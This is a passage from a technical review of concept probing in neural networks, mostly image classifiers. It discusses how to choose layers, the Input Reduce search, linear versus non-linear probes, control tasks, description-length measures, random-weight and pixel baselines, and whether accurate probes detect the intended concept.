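Studies of language models have found similar patterns. *Exploring Concept Depth* (2025) finds that probes succeed on simple tasks in shallow layers, while complex tasks typically need deeper ones. *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations via Linear Probing* (2026) reports that probe accuracy for a word's concreteness rises quickly in early layers, peaks in the middle and then declines.

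Probing the last layers is therefore a rule of thumb with exceptions. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues chose the layers by hand in their study of eight networks. In the ResNets they used only the last of the four stages, because the earlier ones "seemed to not yet capture" the concepts. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) probes a network that recognises individual animals. Concepts such as sex were most separable in the second half of that network. Two linear classifiers, logistic regression and support vector machines, scored almost the same at every layer, so the choice between them hardly affected which layer looked best.

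### What each layer discards

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much convolutional layers discard, without using any concept labels. For each layer, they took the small patches $X$ that its filters read, computed the layer's output, and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patches as $\hat X$. Their measure is

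$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}(X, \hat X)}{\text{variance}(X)}$$

on images not used for fitting. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the decoder does no better than always guessing the average patch.

In seven of the nine ImageNet-trained networks tested, $R^2$ fell from about 1.0 at the start to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the end, among layers whose filters cover more than one position. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last such layer.

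Compression predicted these values more consistently than depth did. To measure compression, Spiridonov and colleagues counted the independent directions that hold 98 per cent of the variance in a layer's input patches and divided by the number of output channels. Four neighbouring layers of ResNet-50 with identical dimensions had ratios of 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6. Their $R^2$ values were 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, so the layer that compressed its input least retained the most information.

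This suggests probing the activations just before a strong bottleneck as well as those after it. But the measure can't predict whether a concept survives, because a layer could lose 70 per cent of the variance and keep everything about yellow bellies, or keep 95 per cent and lose the faint pattern that marks a red eye. In a residual network, a block's input also skips around its convolutions, so what they discard may still reach later blocks.

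Other kinds of network may lose less information from layer to layer. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) examines networks that make predictions from tables of data. Probes worked better on layers after the one they were trained on than on layers before it. The study concludes that each layer adds new features while preserving the previous ones.

### Input Reduce

A probe can read selected units from one layer or several. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite designed a procedure called Input Reduce that searches several layers for a small set of units from which a mapping network can detect the concept.

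1. Start at the output layer with an empty "best set" and a best accuracy of zero.
2. Combine the best set so far with all units of the current layer.
3. Train a mapping network on the activations of these units and measure its accuracy on the validation images.
4. Make this the new best set if it is more accurate than the old one, or equally accurate with fewer units, and if it doesn't exceed a chosen maximum size.
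5. Rank the units by their importance to the mapping network, drop the lowest-ranked 20 per cent, and return to step 3. Give up on this layer when too many rounds in a row bring no new best set.
6. Move one layer towards the input and repeat from step 2. End the search when a layer brings no new best set or when no layers are left.

The number of unsuccessful rounds allowed in a row is called the patience. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite set it to 8, so the ninth consecutive failure ends the search of a layer. To rank the units, they scrambled each one's values and measured how much worse the probe performed. Dropping a fifth of the units each round would reduce a set of 10,480 to about 4 in 35 rounds.

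They applied the procedure to the four best relevant concepts for each train network. The table compares the original probes, which used about 10,500 activations per network, with probes that used only the selected units:

| Network | Concept | Accuracy, all activations | Accuracy, selected units | Units selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | has a freight wagon | 93.7% | 92.6% | 453 |
| A | war train | 97.2% | 99.3% | 4 |
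| A | empty train | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2 |
| A | has a reinforced wagon | 99.5% | 99.3% | 4 |
| B | has a freight wagon | 96.8% | 96.3% | 2,374 |
| B | passenger train | 94.9% | 94.3% | 1,107 |
| B | long train | 96.7% | 97.0% | 534 |
| B | freight train | 95.2% | 94.9% | 1,247 |
| C | has a freight wagon | 94.6% | 95.0% | 519 |
| C | rural train | 98.2% | 99.2% | 7 |
| C | mixed train | 94.8% | 97.5% | 14 |
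| C | has a long wagon | 98.1% | 98.1% | 12 |

The selected sets average 5 per cent of the original inputs, but six of the concepts needed at most 14 units and the other six needed at least 453.

Dropping inputs can raise accuracy because every useless input gives the probe another weight that can fit noise. In the simple model of two separated groups, with $D = 4$ and 400 training images of each kind, cutting 10,480 independent directions to the 4 that contain all the separation raises accuracy from 83 to nearly 98 per cent. The real gains were much smaller, probably because many activations largely repeat each other. Even so, with the same network and number of labelled images, the probe for mixed trains would fail a 95 per cent cut-off using all activations but pass it using 14 of them.

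### What a small set of units shows

If four units are enough to detect war trains with 99.3 per cent accuracy, the information is concentrated and easy to read at those units. A researcher can inspect four units one by one, which would be impractical with all 10,480. By contrast, network B's task depends on whether a train has at least two freight wagons and on the train's length, so concentrating "at least one freight wagon" in a few units would help it little. The evidence may instead be spread over many units that respond to different shapes in different places.

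Some probes may need only a few units because they can use the network's output. All war trains are of type A, so an output of "not type A" already rules out a war train. Among the remaining trains, the probe only has to tell war trains from empty trains, which contain no shapes. The search begins at the output unit, so that unit could be one of the four.

A small set of units may not be the only one that works, or the smallest. If two units carry the same information, a probe needs only one of them, and small differences in the ranking decide which one stays. The procedure restores a dropped unit only if that unit belongs to the current best set. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite state that the procedure gives no formal guarantees about the units it returns. Finding a small set also does not show that the network itself relies on those units.

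The search favours late layers because it starts with them and works backwards. It stops at the first layer that doesn't improve on the best set so far, even if an earlier layer would.

The size limit adds to this bias. In the published pseudocode, a set above the maximum size counts as a failed round. With a maximum of about 10,500 units and a patience of 8, the search can't accept any set from a layer with more than about 62,000 activations, because patience runs out before the set is small enough. Early convolutional layers easily exceed that number. Input Reduce could therefore miss a concept that is clear early in the network and faint near the end.

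The 2025 study by de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used a faster version, with a patience of 3, that ranks each unit by its largest weight in the mapping network. Training also penalises large weights, which pushes useless ones towards zero. With the most training data available, these probes were significantly more accurate than the four other types on seven of the eight networks, the exception being the one for scenes.

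This is good evidence for Input Reduce as a whole, but weaker evidence that choosing units helps. The weight penalty may account for part of the gain. The other probes' scores were also averaged over several layers, some of them presumably poor choices, while Input Reduce could take the best units from any layer.

Results on other networks suggest that sets of two or four units are unusual. In *What are They Thinking?*, a probe for "ambition" with 40 of 4,096 weights reached at least 75 per cent, and adding more weights raised this towards 100 with diminishing returns. Konz and colleagues trained probes in which all but a few weights were zero, and these detected both concepts to some extent, but far less accurately than full probes. The layers ranked similarly for both kinds of probe, so a layer that works well for a large probe is probably a sensible place to try a small one.

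### Choosing a layer by information and regularity

In *Concept Probing*, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues propose a method that automatically selects a layer for each concept by considering how informative and how regular each layer's representations are with respect to that concept. Representations are informative if the activations leave little doubt about whether the concept is present. They are regular, roughly speaking, if images with and without the concept follow an orderly pattern that a probe can learn. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues validated the method on a range of networks and datasets.

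Using both properties makes sense, because if we chose by information alone, we would always pick the input image, however hard the concept is to read from its pixels.

For example, suppose that a concept appears in half the images and that three successive layers represent it as follows:

- In the first layer, the concept is present when exactly one of two activations is high. As in the earlier example, the layer contains the full 1 bit of information, but a linear probe reaches only 75 per cent.
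- In the second, a single activation matches the concept in 95 per cent of images. The layer contains 0.71 bits, and a linear probe reaches 95 per cent.
- In the third, a single activation matches it in 80 per cent of images. The layer contains 0.28 bits, and a linear probe reaches 80 per cent.

Only the second layer does well on both information and simplicity. The first layer has the most information, but a linear probe there fails the 90 per cent cut-off. One threshold on one activation is enough in both the second and third layers, but the third has less information.

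An alternative to predicting the best layer is to train a probe at every layer and compare the results. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) did this for a chess-playing network at successive points in its training, and *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) did it for a network that plays the board game Hex. A full sweep directly measures accuracy, which the cut-off uses. A method that predicts the best layer may pick a worse one, and if a concept's best layer gives 91 per cent, losing two points turns a pass into a failure. The sweep needs one set of images for choosing the layer and another for measuring the chosen probe's accuracy, because the best of many scores tends to be inflated.

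How much computation a selection method saves depends on the probe. Running each image through the network once produces the activations of every layer, and any method that compares layers by their activations also needs this step. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through ResNet-50, so 800 images would take about eight seconds. They could read saved activations from disk at 6,000 per second.

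Sweeping all 16 blocks for 11 concepts means training 176 probes, while a method that selects one block per concept trains only 11. This difference hardly matters for linear probes, so trying every layer is the safer choice. Selecting layers first becomes important when each probe takes a lot of compute to train, or when there are hundreds of layers and concepts. Storage can also be a constraint, because the activations of one middle block of ResNet-50, with 28 by 28 positions and 512 channels, take up about 1.3 gigabytes for 800 images.

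Neither approach guarantees that the chosen layer is special. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) followed 17 concepts through 29 language models and recorded the direction that best separated texts with and without each concept. The direction changed greatly between the start and end of the layers around a peak in separation (average cosine similarity 0.285). Repeated estimates at a single layer agreed at about 0.97, so noise can't explain the change. A concept can therefore stay readable while its direction changes, and a probe trained at one layer may fail at another.

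Henry also compared directions taken just after such a stretch with directions taken at the peak. The later directions did better in 69 per cent of 493 cases, but they beat directions from control layers at a similar depth only 53 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The advantage came from being later in the network rather than from being at the end of the stretch.

### Whether a concept stays in the same place

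Searching for the right layer to probe would be more useful if the same layer also worked for other copies of the network. Konz and colleagues trained ResNet-18 several times from different random starting weights. Probes at the same layer typically reached similar accuracy across copies, so accuracy rose and fell with depth in much the same way each time.

Konz and colleagues then tested whether the concepts depended on particular training images. They estimated how much each training image influenced the probe's answers, deleted the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 most influential images (10,000 is about 8 per cent of the training set), retrained the networks and trained new probes. Probe accuracy didn't change for either concept, and they conclude that the concept's location didn't change either.

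The evidence for that conclusion is thin. They probed the networks retrained without those images only at the third of four stages, so they could not have noticed the concept becoming easier to read at another stage. The validation sets were also small. A score of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about 4.5 points with the 170 images for "snakes" and about 13 points with the 20 images for "high-low frequency". The comparison between networks with different starting weights covers more layers and is better evidence for stability.

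Changing the task affects late layers most, at least by the reconstruction measure. Spiridonov and colleagues trained the same two designs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Recoverability was similar for the two datasets in the early and middle layers but diverged in the late layers. In the last layer of VGG16 it was 0.98 for 10 classes and 0.75 for 100.

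Layers with random weights showed the same gap when they received the same inputs, so the gap came from the inputs and not from what the layer had learned. Activations that have already lost most of their variety are easy to reconstruct, so the 10-class network's higher value doesn't mean that it preserved more of the picture.

When a network is retrained, individual units are much less likely than layers to keep their roles. Swapping two units in a fully connected layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's output, so which unit takes on a given role is arbitrary. Alain and Bengio note that two separately trained copies may use corresponding neurons for entirely different things. The four units that detect war trains are therefore specific to that copy of network A. After retraining, one can reasonably start with the same layer but has to search for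 the units again.

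## Whether the accuracy comes from the network or from the probe

A probe is a trained classifier, so even at the best layer it may compute part of the concept itself. Suppose a network has one unit that outputs 1 when a train has a long wagon and another that outputs 1 when it has a freight wagon, and no later unit combines them. A probe with a hidden layer can use these units to learn "has a long wagon or a freight wagon, but not both" with 100 per cent accuracy, although the network never computes that concept. With enough labels, a large enough probe could learn almost any visible concept from an early layer, or from the pixels.

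Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this problem for language models in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asking whether a high score means that the representation encodes the property or that the probe has "just learned the task". Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on skill as well as materials.

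### The case for linear probes

A unit in a fully connected layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, just as a linear probe does. If a linear probe can detect yellow bellies from a layer's activations, a single unit in the next layer could do so with the same weights, though the network may not contain such a unit. A probe with hidden layers can be accurate even when no single unit in the next layer could detect the concept.

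The argument is weaker for convolutional layers, because a linear probe on the flattened array can combine evidence from opposite corners of the picture, which no single unit in the next convolutional layer can do.

A linear probe can also build a concept that no unit in the network detects. In the example of the two train units, a probe that adds their outputs and sets the threshold at 1.5 detects trains with both a long wagon and a freight wagon.

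### The case for non-linear probes

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite argue that weighted sums are in general insufficient for human-defined concepts, so some of their mapping networks have hidden layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, illustrate the difficulty with a network that classifies tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Training makes the four classes linearly separable before the final layer, but it doesn't require a linear boundary between the striped animals (tigers and zebras) and the others.

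Suppose the network's last hidden layer has two units, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). If the final layer uses each class's coordinates as its weights, a tiger scores 2 for "tiger", 0 for "lion" and "cow", and −2 for "zebra". The network classifies all four animals correctly. But tigers and zebras are at opposite corners of a square, so a linear probe for stripes gets at most three of the four classes right.

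The problem depends on having few dimensions. If there is a third unit and the four classes no longer lie in one plane, a flat boundary can separate any two of them from the other two. The ResNet-50 for 200 bird species has 2,048 channels before its final layer. If each species formed a tight cluster there, a linear probe could almost certainly pick out any list of species. Real clusters are spread out and may overlap, so how often linear probes fail has to be measured.

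Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the flat boundary with a classifier based on nearness. In its simplest form, it computes

$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\kappa(a, a_i^{+}) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\kappa(a, a_i^{-}),$$

where $a$ is the list of activations for a new image, $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ are those for labelled images with and without the concept, and $\kappa$ is large when two lists are close together. A positive result means that the concept is present. In the experiments they used a support vector classifier, which keeps only some of the labelled examples.

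They tested it on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species. For each concept, they used 200 examples with it, 200 without it and 100 for testing. The nearness classifier was substantially more accurate than a linear one, especially in the deepest layers. They suggest this is because deeper layers have fewer dimensions, which makes linear separation harder by Cover's theorem. This can explain only part of the difference, because the theorem is about fitting the training labels, and extra dimensions also make it easier to fit noise.

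Their choice of concepts also favours flexible probes, because the concepts are unambiguously associated with the classes. For example, whether a digit contains a loop depends mostly on which digit it is. In a deep layer where each digit forms its own cluster, a flexible probe can learn which clusters contain digits with loops, even if the network has no general representation of loops.

*Cause and Effect* (2021) raises the same difficulty for the earlier layers of an image network. The researchers deliberately built in a relationship between a "cat" caption and the class "dog", which a non-linear classifier revealed and a linear one missed. The study attributes the linear classifier's failure to earlier layers, where activations usually represent low-level features. But if a layer contains only low-level features, the non-linear classifier may have assembled the concept from them.

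### The information-theoretic argument

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the worry about powerful probes altogether. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the activations $A$ and the concept label $C$, which is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $C$. If a probe's average loss on held-out data is $L$ bits per label, then

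$$I(C; A) = H(C) - H(C \mid A) \;\ge\; H(C) - L.$$

Suppose a concept appears in half the images, so $H(C)$ is 1 bit. A linear probe with a loss of 0.5 bits shows that the activations contain at least 0.5 bits about the concept, and a larger probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows that they contain at least 0.7. The second estimate is closer to the true amount. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex.

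Pimentel and colleagues use the same reasoning to prove that if different inputs always produce different activations, a perfect probe would score the same on every layer as on the raw input. Processing cannot add information, and under this condition it removes none either. The researchers accept that such a probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the representation. They recommend studying how easily a probe can extract the information, but leave open how to measure this.

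The argument is sound if the question is only whether the information is present. Finding out what the network has computed requires a different measure, because the pixels already contain information about every visible concept.

### How five types of probe ranked

The eight image networks probed by de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues allow a direct comparison. Of their five types of probe, ridge regression, which is linear, and the mapping network, which has a hidden layer of 10 units, did best on average. Both use regularisation, a penalty that training adds to the loss to keep the weights small:

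$$\text{ridge: } \lambda\sum_i w_i^2, \qquad\qquad \text{mapping network: } \lambda\sum_i |w_i|.$$

The researchers tried nine values of the weight penalty λ between 0.01 and 100 for ridge regression and used 0.001 for the mapping network. Logistic regression, the decision trees and the plain neural network were less accurate on average than these two probes. The plain network has the same hidden layer as the mapping network but no weight penalty. On this evidence, penalizing large weights matters more than whether the probe is linear, which makes sense when a probe has thousands of inputs and is trained on a few hundred labelled images.

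The mapping network did significantly better on seven of the eight networks, but this is weak evidence for non-linear probes because the mapping network could also choose units from several layers. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that ridge regression gained least when they raised the number of training images from 500 to 1,000, so flexible probes may have more to gain from large training sets. On the trains, Ferreira and colleagues recovered the definitions of types A and C using only single-layer probes, which counts against de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's claim that weighted sums are generally insufficient.

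### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with ELMo, a language model, and trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 options. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word occurred. No grammatical knowledge helps with this task, so a probe can only succeed by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

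| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raises accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the meaningless one. The probe's high score on the real task is therefore poor evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech in a usable form. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3 per cent and a simpler one reached 89.0. Some information therefore seems to need a non-linear probe.

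Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selectivity is higher for probes that memorise poorly, even though memorising is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes read from a model with random weights. Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe, so a difference in selectivity between two layers may only mean that words are easier to identify in one of them.

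Researchers have used control tasks mainly on language models, and the method doesn't carry over directly to photographs. Words recur, so a probe can memorise a word's random tag in training and use it again in the test. If each photograph independently gets one of two random labels, nothing learned in training helps with new photographs, and any probe scores about 50 per cent. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shows this pattern in sequence models on a task with two possible answers. Control probes with shuffled labels averaged between 49.8 and 50.2 per cent, while the real probes scored almost 100.

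This kind of control can expose a faulty procedure or a lucky score. Crabbé and van der Schaar used a permutation test, which is based on the same idea, and found that all their concept classifiers were significant except some on two layers of the bird network. *What are They Thinking?* randomises either the training labels or the text given to the model and checks whether accuracy falls sharply. But these tests can't detect when a probe computes the concept itself, because even a very powerful probe fails on random labels.

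A control task on images is informative only if its labels depend on something that recurs across images. With birds, one could assign a random label to each species and use it for every photograph of that species. A probe that scores 95 per cent on this task can memorise almost any list of species, so a score of 95 per cent on "yellow belly" might come from memorising which species have yellow bellies.

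*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a finer label-shuffling control on language models. Its probes could score well just by detecting a hidden state's position in the text, so one control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases. A similar control for birds would shuffle the yellow-belly labels among photographs of the same species to test whether the probe detects more than the species.

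The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues report that a linear classifier given only the pixels of traffic signs averages 84 per cent accuracy on sign concepts. With a random label for each image, it would score about 50 per cent, so its selectivity would be about 34 points even though there is no network to probe.

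### Measuring the effort a probe needs

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, try to measure how hard it is to get from activations to labels. Suppose two people both have the activations for 800 images, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. If the activations show a clear pattern, a probe can predict most labels and the message can be short. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must include the bits needed to describe it.

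Their online code includes this cost indirectly. The sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe, at one bit each for a yes-or-no concept. Both people then train the same probe on that block and use it to compress the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. If the blocks end at labels $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} (t_{i+1} - t_i)\,\ell_i,$$

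where $\ell_i$ is the loss, in bits per label, of a probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels and applied to the next block.

For example, suppose the blocks end at 100, 200, 400 and 800 labels. If the losses for one layer are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4 bits per label, the message takes 100 + 50 + 90 + 160 = 400 bits. If another layer's losses are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, its message takes 490 bits. Both probes end with the same loss, but the concept is easier to learn from the first layer, which has the shorter message.

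Voita and Titov measured description length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7 per cent on parts of speech and 96.3 per cent on the random tags. Accuracy therefore makes the random tags look better encoded, but description length reverses the order, with 173 kilobits for parts of speech and 302 for the random tags. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly for eight of the ten probe sizes tested, and description length for none.

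This is good evidence that description length depends less than accuracy does on the choice of probe, but it comes from language models. Voita and Titov also tested a code that counts the bits for the probe's weights directly, and its results agreed with those of the online code. They note that Blier and Ollivier (2018) had found such a code very inefficient on images, so the online code is the safer choice for image networks. It uses the curve of performance against number of labels, which a careful study would measure anyway, and needs no new kind of probe.

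Even a short message doesn't show that the network made the concept easy to read, because the concept may already have been easy to read from the input.

### Networks with random weights

One can test what training contributes by probing a network of the same design with random weights. Random filters respond differently to different patterns, so their outputs preserve much of the information in the image, and the non-linear units between layers can make some properties easier to separate. If a probe does equally well on the random network, its score on the trained network is no evidence that the trained network learned the concept.

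Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, applied linear probes to untrained versions of two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. In one dataset, each image shows a shape with a certain texture and colour. A probe could identify the colour perfectly from either untrained network.

In a second dataset, small copies of one letter form the outline of a larger letter. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified either letter more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent by chance. Probes on an untrained ResNet-50 did so about 25 per cent of the time. Chance level is therefore a poor baseline, and a trained network has to be compared with an untrained one of the same architecture.

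Hermann and Lampinen then trained the networks to recognise one feature at a time. Probes for that feature became more accurate unless they were already perfect. Probes for the other features became less accurate than on the untrained network but stayed above chance. For example, a texture probe might be 60 per cent accurate on the untrained network and 40 per cent accurate after the network is trained on shapes. Training would have made textures harder to read, but comparing the 40 per cent only with chance would suggest that the network had learned about textures.

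Training can suppress even useful features. When shape and colour predicted the class equally well, AlexNet relied more on colour, and shape became harder to read from some layers than it was before training. A score below the random-weight baseline therefore doesn't prove that a concept is irrelevant to the task.

In a language model, a probe can score almost as well on an untrained layer as on a trained one. On one task, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first contextual layer and 96.3 per cent on an untrained layer placed on top of ELMo's word vectors, so both would pass a 90 per cent cut-off. The gap was wider for grammatical dependencies, where the probe scored 89.7 per cent on the trained layer and 79.9 per cent on the untrained one.

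### Raw pixels and a shared cut-off

The simplest baseline leaves out the network and trains a classifier directly on the input. This baseline matters in a non-image example from Crabbé and van der Schaar, who trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer and probed it for a five-level grade that doctors use. Linear classifiers recognised the grades with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy, and Crabbé and van der Schaar take this as strong evidence that the network separates patients by grade. But doctors compute the grade from two scores that are among the network's inputs, so a classifier trained on the inputs alone might have done as well.

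De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues report a pixel baseline for each of their six image datasets. They call it concept separability, the accuracy of a linear model that predicts the concepts directly from the images. The table shows what these scores imply for a probe with 90 per cent accuracy:

| Dataset | Accuracy from pixels | Lead of a 90% probe | Share of pixel errors it removes | Accuracy needed to halve the errors |
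|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains | 52% | 38 points | 79% | 76% |
| Clothing | 58% | 32 points | 76% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 59% | 31 points | 76% | 79.5% |
| Scenes | 63% | 27 points | 73% | 81.5% |
| Birds | 63% | 27 points | 73% | 81.5% |
| Traffic signs | 84% | 6 points | 38% | 92% |

For example, a train probe and a traffic-sign probe both just reach the cut-off with 90 per cent accuracy, but the baseline, a pixel classifier, is 52 per cent accurate for trains and 84 per cent for signs. Per 100 images, the probe therefore makes 38 fewer errors than the pixel classifier for trains, but only 6 fewer for signs. Both probes guarantee 0.53 bits of information, of which the pixel classifier already guarantees 0.37 bits for signs and almost none for trains.

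The probe's 6-point lead on traffic signs is also hard to establish, because it amounts to only 12 of the study's 200 test images. If only the probe is right on 20 images and only the pixel classifier is right on 8, the margin of error is about 5 points, just under the lead. With 1,000 train images, a lead of 38 points is clear.

A single cut-off of 90 per cent is therefore strict for trains and lenient for traffic signs. Requiring a fixed lead over the baseline doesn't solve this, because a lead of 20 points on traffic signs would require an accuracy of 104 per cent. Requiring a probe to make at most half as many errors as the baseline is possible on every dataset, and gives cut-offs from 76 to 92 per cent. One half is as arbitrary as 90 per cent, but it requires the same proportional reduction in errors on each dataset.

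The published scores are too coarse for setting such cut-offs, since there is only one per dataset and each concept needs its own baseline. Among the sign concepts, for example, "blue" is probably easy to read from pixels and the symbol for a speed limit of 80 much harder.

A linear pixel baseline can also make the network look better than it is. On the train images, a pixel classifier has more than six times as many inputs as the probes, so with the same few hundred labels it can fit noise far more easily. It also has one fixed weight per pixel, so it is nearly useless for detecting a wagon that can appear in different places. Part of the 38-point lead may come from the network's convolutional design rather than its training, and probing an untrained network would show how much.

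Convolutional networks trained from pixels are a tougher baseline because they can handle changes of position, but the train probes usually beat those as well. If probes of this size could derive concepts from whatever visual detail was left in the activations, they should also have detected open roofs, which are easy to see, but they failed. So for the trains, the high scores come mostly from the networks.

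How much the probe contributes to the accuracy still varies by concept. *What are They Thinking?* treats shrinking a probe's input as a further control, on the reasoning that a probe with few weights has little capacity to learn a concept by itself. By that reasoning, the probe for mixed trains on network C, which needs only 14 units, contributes little, while the probe for freight wagons on network B, which uses 2,374, may well contribute much more.

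## Whether an accurate probe detects the named concept

Even when all of a probe's accuracy comes from information in the network, the probe can detect something other than the named concept. If most photographs of horses show a pasture, a probe that responds to grass will be right about most of them, and random-label controls would not reveal the problem. A feature that predicts a concept in the data without being part of it is called a spurious correlation. Concept alignment is the degree to which a probe responds to the intended concept rather than to whatever accompanies it. Two studies tested the alignment of probes, one with drawings of trains and the other with photographs, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

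### Covering parts of the picture

To rule out that their train probes were "finding meaningless correlations" in the activations, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite slid a grey square over each image, ran every covered version through the probed network, and recorded how the probe's output changed with the square's position. The resulting map shows which parts of the image affect the probe's output.

One image shows a train with two freight wagons, one carrying a hexagon and the other a diamond. The probe for freight trains changed its output only when the square hid one of these wagons, which is correct because a freight train needs at least two freight wagons. Another image shows a train with two long wagons. The output of the probe for "has a long wagon" fell only when the square covered part of both long wagons. This is also correct, because one long wagon is enough.

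De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite made maps for each of 12 probes on 100 images. In 94 per cent of the images, they could interpret the map precisely given the concept, which they call strong evidence that the probes respond to the right visual features. All 12 probes would pass a 90 per cent accuracy cut-off.

The example with two long wagons is hard to explain unless the probe follows the concept closely. The 94 per cent figure is weaker evidence, because the researchers judged the maps by eye and knew which concept each map belonged to. Someone who expects a long wagon will readily accept a dark patch on a long wagon. In a stricter test, people would match unlabelled maps to the right concepts.

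The maps also show where a probe responds, but not which feature it responds to. A square that covers a passenger car hides its circle, walls and roof together. If the other wagons are empty, a probe that responds to any shape inside a wagon would produce the same map as one that responds to circles.

The synthetic images limit the result further. No drawing rule links the landscape behind a train to any of the concepts, so spurious correlations can arise only between parts of the train, as with the length of type C trains. The occlusion test could have revealed a probe that relied on the background, but using the background would not have made a probe more accurate on these images.

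### Probes that never saw the concept

In photographs, objects usually appear in their typical surroundings. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, in *Probing the Probes*, examined linear probes on a late layer of ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object, such as buildings, dogs and cars. For each kind, they did the following:

1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it.
2. Run this probe on further images without the object, and collect 50 that it wrongly classifies as showing it.
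3. Train a second probe on these 50 false positives, labelled "present", and the 50 images without the object from step 1, labelled "absent". None of its training images shows the object.
4. Test both probes on the same 100 new images with the object and 100 without it, using the correct labels.

The ordinary probes averaged 81 per cent accuracy and the second probes 74 per cent. The mean cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.62. For comparison, the similarity between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together, was 0.44. Many of the false positives for "car" showed roads and buildings, and many of those for "building" showed sky. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary probes depend heavily on spurious correlations and that accuracy is an unreliable measure of alignment.

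The experiment supports this conclusion less directly than it seems to, because the first probe selects the second one's training images. In the simple model of two overlapping groups, suppose that an ordinary probe has found the right direction and is 81 per cent accurate. Its false positives are the images without the concept that lie furthest towards the other group, and they differ from the rest only along the probe's direction. A second probe trained on enough of these false positives would find the same direction and also score about 81 per cent, even though the model contains no spurious feature.

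The similarity of 0.62 has the same weakness, and it is also inflated because both probes use the same 50 images as examples without the concept. If each direction were the difference between two group averages, and those averages differed only by noise, sharing one group would produce a similarity of about 0.5. Applying the procedure to a synthetic concept without spurious correlations would show how high both figures get for a well-aligned probe.

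Other results in the study suggest that copying is not the whole explanation. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues removed from the ordinary probe's direction the component it shares with the second probe's, then optimised images to strongly activate what remained. For "car", the images generated from the original direction had included vegetation and stretches of road, which were much fainter after the removal. If the second probe had only copied a correct direction, removing the shared component should have weakened the car as well. This evidence again depends on judging pictures by eye.

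The false positives also differ in kind. Many of those for "dog" showed other animals. A probe that responds to fur and snouts has learned something too broad, but dogs have fur and snouts, whereas a road is not part of a car. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call any feature spurious if it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it, which covers both cases.

### Probes above 90 per cent

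It is unclear whether the result holds for probes that would pass a 90 per cent cut-off. The study plots each concept as a point but gives no average for the most accurate probes. Repeating the procedure with only these probes would take more images. Collecting 50 false positives takes about 500 images without the concept if the probe is right on 90 per cent of them, and about 5,000 if it is right on 99 per cent. The problem of copying would remain. In the simple model, the second probe would score about 88 per cent if the first scored 90.

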